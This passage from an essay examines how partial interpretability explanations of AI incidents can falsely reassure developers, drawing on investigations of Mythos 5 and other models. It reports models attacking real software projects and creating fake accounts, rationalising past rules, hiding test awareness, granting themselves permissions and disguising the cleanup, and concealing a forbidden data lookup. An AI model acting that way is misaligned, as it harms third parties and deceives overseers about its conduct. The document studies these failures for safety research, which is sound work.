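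The NLA and the T-lens avoided this problem because neither depends on the model's account being true, and their results agreed with the new diagnosis. But the diagnosis would have been much the same without them. Nobody found separate evidence to confirm what the NLA descriptions implied, whereas in the audit of Opus 4.6 such descriptions led researchers to faulty training data.

### Similar incidents with different triggers

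The July report had offered one explanation for three incidents. Resampling showed that the three models responded to different things.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. When asked directly, it said so 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also claimed to have permission to be there. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference. The model acted against the company's system in 69% of unedited runs and in 67% of runs where the researchers had added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read data. A firmer message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

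The research model at first seemed the most reassuring of the three, because it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic repeatedly reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

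The research model also behaved much better when it was allowed to stop. Its assigned target had shut down partway through, which made the task impossible. When the researchers told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

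A developer who had studied only Mythos 5 might have concluded that the models needed clearer evidence that their situation was real. Such evidence would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because its behavior depended on permission.

### The search for a cause in training

These results describe what stops the models but don't explain why Mythos 5 came to reason this way. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause.

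Milder forms of biased reasoning were fairly common in training. In about 2% of episodes late in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The rate had fallen since the start, so training did not seem to reward the habit consistently. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. It was correct, because the websites were mock-ups. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

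Anthropic probably made matters worse by leaving a few exercises out of Mythos 5's training. These exercises set impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and released the one without, partly because staff found it more usable. Later, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

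This evidence is useful because it comes from changing the training and comparing the results, although none of it came from features or circuits. It identifies something that reduces biased reasoning, but the biased reasoning may have had a different cause.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the maintainer's side rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. The investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122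 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

AISI was more careful than Anthropic about what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on 4 August, five days after Anthropic's first explanation, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The Record quotes AISI as accepting that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

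The full investigation appeared on 23 October. In long runs, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary, to keep the record short enough for the model to read. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one of these summaries to insert as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

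After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the original attack every time. The results may differ because reminders fade. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output and observed the model for a few turns, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary and observed the model for up to 50 turns.

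Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, for instance, often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, even though that was the actual year. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, so this is good evidence of bias, which doesn't depend on knowing what the model really believed.

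AISI's investigation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement about biased reasoning is not fully independent. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of records. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

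### Two accounts of why newer models did better

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises that offered a chance to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about why the newer models improved. In September Anthropic had credited better training, citing among other things the version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in accepting failure. AISI's researchers thought the newer models might instead be better at noticing when someone was testing whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more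 often. AISI said it could not rule out this explanation, but did not claim that it accounted for the whole improvement.

Anthropic's training experiment doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic measured the result in simulations too, and the extra training might have made the model better at recognising tests. The chain of thought doesn't settle it either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

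Interpretability could help test AISI's suspicion. Researchers can already steer a model towards or away from activity associated with tests, so they could rerun AISI's exercises with that activity suppressed. A sharp rise in attacks would support the suspicion. However, they would have to separate two similar beliefs. A model that suspects an alignment test tends to behave better, while a model that thinks the internet is simulated seems to behave worse. If steering weakened both beliefs, two large effects could cancel out and leave the attack rate unchanged.

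A model can also have a low attack rate because attacks seem impractical. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, ever delivered malicious code. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore deliver malicious code if doing so were easier.

### The diagnosis against the six requirements

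A fatigue engineer would recognise parts of this work, particularly the practice of changing one condition and counting the failures. But the account of the mechanism is still a sketch. "Biased reasoning" describes a pattern in what the model writes and does, and nobody has yet identified the features or circuits that produce it. Craver's complaint about filler terms applies here, although the researchers have shown that the pattern responds in specific ways to evidence, permission and reminders.

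No one has identified an internal cause either. The NLA's signs of rationalisation are candidates, but Anthropic did not steer with them to see whether attacks became more or less common. The signs also appeared in only about 4% of the relevant answers, so they would be of little use as a gauge of failure.

The severity of a model's biased reasoning, as graders judge it from the model's text, might serve as an external driver. Anthropic measured this severity across models and separately measured how often each model took a severely harmful action in 150 simulated capture-the-flag runs.

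| Model | Average biased-reasoning score (1 is best) | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% |

If the score drove the harm in a simple way, Opus 4.7 should have been worse than Mythos 5, and much worse than Opus 5. Some other quantity must matter a lot, perhaps persistence or ability. A law might combine several quantities, as ΔK does, but these figures aren't enough to identify them. Without a law, researchers can't calculate a threshold. They know only that strong hints fail to stop Mythos 5 and that a recent, plain statement usually does stop it.

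Models have been tested in a narrow range of conditions, and results change at the edges of that range. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, Mythos 5 had a far worse rate than the older Sonnet 4.6 (82% against 27%). But in simulated coding tasks that the model could not finish without leaving its test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often (70% of runs against 59%). Rates also vary with the test. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of Anthropic's simulated runs, and delivered malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's. These two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a developer could hardly use them to choose a safety margin.

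The diagnosis has been more useful for preventing a repeat. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise is solvable before they run it, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). It has also installed a monitor that blocks any attempt to leave a test environment and ends the run, whatever caused the attempt.

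## Whether partial explanations reassure falsely

A partial explanation can make people stop looking too soon. Investigators may find and fix a real cause of an anomaly, see the visible symptom disappear, and close the case while another cause remains unexamined. The crew at Macondo found and repaired a real leak in the rubber ring, but the cement was leaking too. The symptom came back within the hour, whereas a rare anomaly in an AI model might not return for months. Relying on an explanation is riskier than using a monitor that ends any run in which a model tries to leave its test environment, because the monitor works even if nobody knows why the model tries.

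### An explanation that reached Congress

Anthropic's account of 30 July 2026 came close to giving false reassurance through a partial explanation. The configuration error was real, and sealing the test environment would have prevented those particular attacks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

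The fix would have left the other cause in place, because Mythos 5 also attacked a real project in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where it had been given internet access deliberately.

The first search for incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the search left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling records for an outside review by METR, which had not yet begun, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

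In this case people reopened the question within weeks. They had good reason to, since the attacks had victims and the press was watching. A developer who explains away a minor oddity in a coding assistant is under much less pressure to look again.

### How people judge explanations

Psychologists have studied why people might accept an explanation as complete too soon. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how each device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, which is a concern for mechanistic interpretability because it aims to explain models through their mechanisms.

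Researchers have also tested whether people accept an explanation more readily when it mentions the brain. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations for 18 findings in psychology. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the result. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

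*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience led novices and students to rate bad explanations more highly. It did not have this effect on experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained it.

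The effect has been replicated. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 430 people, and again the neuroscience mostly impressed those with less expertise. In their fitted model, the boost disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. There is less support for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it.

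Expertise may not protect interpretability researchers from false reassurance. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the gap was not significantly wider among experts. Some experienced academics gave the highest rating to an explanation that only restated the result. The people who decide whether to release a model may also know much less about features and circuits than the people who prepared the charts.

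The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the brain scans in these experiments were irrelevant, whereas a partial explanation of a model contains true and relevant information. That information should raise people's confidence somewhat, so the question is whether it raises it too much. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) addresses this more directly, using explanations of machine-learning models. Users tended to infer more from an explanation than its facts supported, and those who misread one were overconfident. Users misread easily understood explanations more often, so writing more clearly may not solve the problem.

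Professionals can make similar mistakes. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular interpretability tools to look for common problems in a model, then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) summarises the main finding as frequent misuse of the tools and too much trust in their results. The tools show how much each input contributed to a prediction, but they don't identify features or circuits inside the model.

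None of these studies tested AI developers judging a misbehaving frontier model. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give developers the record of an anomaly, show half of them a true but partial account of its mechanism, and ask everyone how often the anomaly will recur and how confident they are. If the developers who saw the account were more confident but no more accurate, the account would have falsely reassured them. Until someone runs such a study, the psychological evidence makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

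### Tools that make an explanation look better than it is

Careful researchers can still be misled if their methods produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. They collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron and looked for a common theme. They often found a clear one, but sentences from another dataset gave a different, equally clear theme. Each dataset covers only a narrow part of English, so its top examples look more alike than the neuron's full range of inputs, and a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the theme they found.

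A neuron's themes can look unrelated but turn out to share a single function when researchers examine what the neuron adds to the output, as Shone and Dunlap found with the neuron for "John". Even then, a label based on the first theme alone would have been wrong, which supports Bolukbasi's advice to test a label on several datasets.

Causal tests can mislead too. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda examined experiments in which researchers copy part of an activation, along one direction, from one run into another. If the output changes to match the other run, they usually conclude that the direction carries the relevant information. A toy network with three internal numbers shows how this can fail:

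$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network copies its input x into the first number, but nothing reads it. The second number is always 0, although the output would use it if it weren't. All the real work happens in the third. Now suppose a researcher tests the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third number entirely. Copying the component along v from a run with input x′ gives

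$$h = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\; \frac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right), \qquad y = (x'-x) + x = x'$$

The experiment has activated a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and this changes the output exactly as it would change if v carried the input. Makelov and colleagues found examples in real models, including on the indirect-object task.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. The dispute is partly about what the word "illusion" should cover, but a developer investigating an anomaly still faces a practical risk. A fix aimed at a pathway the model doesn't normally use could pass every test built on the same experiment.

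Sparse autoencoders can also find convincing features in networks with random parameters. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that automatic scoring rated such features about as interpretable as those from trained models, perhaps partly because the input text has structure that a random network partly preserves. They do not conclude that autoencoders are useless, but recommend routinely comparing the scores with those from a random network. They also recommend measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature that merely responds to one word is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

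These errors all make an explanation look better than it is. A neuron looks simpler than it is, a direction seems to affect behavior in a way it doesn't, or a feature looks learned when it isn't. Researchers caught these errors by adding a control that earlier work had left out, such as a second dataset or a random network. Such controls take little effort, but a team with a deadline and a plausible answer can easily skip them.

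### What safety arguments rest on

False reassurance would matter most if a company used a partial explanation to justify releasing a dangerous model. So far, published safety arguments do not seem to rely heavily on interpretability.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting on their own "very low, but not fully negligible". In a talk about the project, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained that the team had originally wanted three independent arguments: that the model was incapable of serious sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that staff would catch it in time. Interpretability would have contributed to the argument about intentions.

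None of the three worked well enough alone. Without monitoring, models could already do a lot of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that some rare context would make a model act out of character. The team ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims about nine routes to catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

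By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. None of the eight main claims in the misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mentions interpretability by name. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. The report supports this with experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Interpretability evidence would belong mostly to the alignment assessment.

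METR also reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions.

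The reviewers evidently didn't rely on a mechanistic account of the models' good behaviour, as they could have if it had been strong. This makes false reassurance somewhat less of a worry today. The worry will be greater next year, because an argument from limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and something else will have to replace it. Companies will then be under pressure to rely more on evidence about a model's internals, possibly before that evidence has improved.

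### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was far better than earlier models at recognising when someone was testing it, an anomaly that undermines Anthropic's own tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers eventually decided this was not malicious. People also behave better when they think someone is watching, and that isn't sinister.

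The innocent reading may well be correct about the model's motives, but it leaves open how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which is what the tests are meant to measure. Anthropic partly addressed this by steering the model away from test awareness, and some misbehaviour became more common. The innocent reading predicts this result, since a model that behaves well because it thinks someone cares should behave worse when it thinks nobody does, for example during a routine overnight job.

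A little arithmetic shows how far the test results could be off. Let r be the rate of misbehaviour across all tests, w the share of tests that the model recognises, and $r_{\text{rec}}$ its rate of misbehaviour in those. Its rate in the tests it does not recognise is then

$$r_{\text{unrec}} = \frac{r - w\,r_{\text{rec}}}{1-w}$$

Transformer reports that interpretability tools found a suspicion of testing that the model never wrote down in about 29% of transcripts from the later model Mythos Preview. If the model behaved perfectly in all of these and recognised no other tests, its true failure rate would be only about 1.4 times the measured one. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, the true rate would be ten times the measured one. If it recognised all of them, the tests would provide no information about its behaviour elsewhere. These corrections don't depend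 on the model's motive, so a developer could be right that the awareness is harmless in intent and still have the wrong failure rate.

### Explanations that raised the alarm

Interpretability can also expose a falsely reassuring explanation. An early version of Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. According to Transformer, features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time. A tool much like an NLA produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step.

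In another test, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it was not supposed to read. It did not admit this, and chose a margin of error that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The tool's description of the model's activations included the idea of cheating while keeping "plausible deniability".

Neither account is complete enough to establish how often the model would do this or what would make it worse. But in both cases an innocent explanation was available, and the partial evidence from inside the model counted against it. NLA descriptions contain some false claims, so they would be weak evidence on their own. In the first case, though, separate features agreed with them, and the model's actions were suspicious even without the descriptions.

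Anthropic thought the model had no hidden goal and was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means. That explanation is also reassuring, and it deserves the same scrutiny as the model's remark about tidying.

A partial explanation can also help developers decide where to look next, as the heads that Zhang and colleagues restored in GPT-2 did by pointing to the object in the sentence. Without any explanation, a developer would have had to guess. The false reassurance comes from people using a partial explanation to end an investigation instead of to direct it.

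### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Finding a mechanism for deception inside a model gives researchers a reason to worry, but searching and finding none is a much weaker reason to relax. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, when there could be one in the other 70%.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism before the search, and the search raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless models. The table gives the chance of a dangerous mechanism after each result.

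| Chance that the search detects a mechanism that exists | After it finds one | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

If a search has a detection rate of 30%, a positive result raises the probability of danger from 10% to 40%, while a negative result lowers it only to 7.6%. With a detection rate of 95%, a negative result is very reassuring. The asymmetry therefore comes from weak searches rather than from logic. Engineers routinely rely on negative results, as the Air Force did when an F-111 survived its cold test.

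Nobody can yet rely on a search for deception in the same way. Researchers often search a sparse autoencoder's version of the activations rather than the model itself. Barez and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may rebuild the activations by a different algorithm, so a mechanism missing from the autoencoder could still exist in the model. A team might also clear a model after checking the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malice, and miss a feature with a harmless label that contributes to the deception. And if developers train or select models using a detector, the models may learn to represent deception in a form the detector misses, so a detection rate measured last year could be too high for current models.

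Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting faults in models and counting how many an auditor finds. But the result may depend on the details of the tool. When Anthropic tested NLAs this way, the result depended on the choice of layer. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

Another check is to test a method on known cases. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents it already knew about. This is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the scan.

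Positive results can also mislead. A feature labelled as dangerous may be active because the model is about to refuse, as happened with the risky-code feature in Mythos Preview. In the first row of the table, 60% of the alarms are false. The alarms are still worth having, because a false one usually takes some researchers a few days to investigate, while a missed mechanism could do far more harm.

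### Safeguards

Developers are less likely to close a case too early if they write down what their explanation predicts before they test it. If they believe a fault in the training data causes a model to switch languages, they might predict that removing the faulty data will cut the rate of switching from 1 in 1,000 conversations to below 1 in 100,000, and that the rate will fall equally for every language. They should also write down what result would make them reopen the case. Without such a record, people can adjust the explanation to fit whatever happens, as NASA did after an O-ring eroded past the calculated limit.

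Registering a study plan helps even when researchers depart from it, because readers can see what changed. Väth and colleagues registered a plan for 1,000 participants to each rate four explanations. They ran out of time at 584, many of whom gave no ratings, and their analysis included people who had rated fewer than four. The result was much the same when they left those people out.

Someone should also be responsible for developing the best rival explanation and finding an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Anthropic ran such an experiment on the Mythos 5 incident only after it had published its first explanation. Comparing explanations side by side helps people judge them. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that Weisberg's participants were generally good at picking the better of two explanations, except when the bad one mentioned neuroscience and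 the good one did not. The rival should therefore be presented as well as the favoured explanation. The comparison is unfair if the favoured explanation comes with feature diagrams and the rival gets one sentence at the end of a memo.

Developers who explain a model's behavior with a circuit should report how closely the circuit's errors agree with the model's, as well as the circuit's faithfulness. Anyone shown only the faithfulness of the hand-built circuit in GPT-2 would think the explanation was nearly complete. Developers should also report how well a trivial rule does, because one such rule matched GPT-2 more often than that circuit did.

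Every explanation needs a stated range of validity, covering the models, prompts and stages of training on which someone has tested it. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what share of the model they examined and word their claims to match. Researchers who examined only the tenth of components with the highest scores, for example, should say they found no deception circuit among those components, not that none exists. Barez and colleagues also warn that interpretability tools fail silently. A steering direction can stop working without producing an error message, so developers need to schedule new checks after each round of training and each change to the tools a model can use. An airliner is grounded when it reaches the FAA's limit of validity, and an explanation's range of validity would need a similar consequence to be more than a caveat.

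Outsiders can test an explanation only if they can see the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are currently too general to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore considers auditing them premature and argues that outside investigators should form specific hypotheses, test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Cotra concedes that this transparency has limits. METR described its methods in a recent investigation of an OpenAI incident but did not share its prompts or code.
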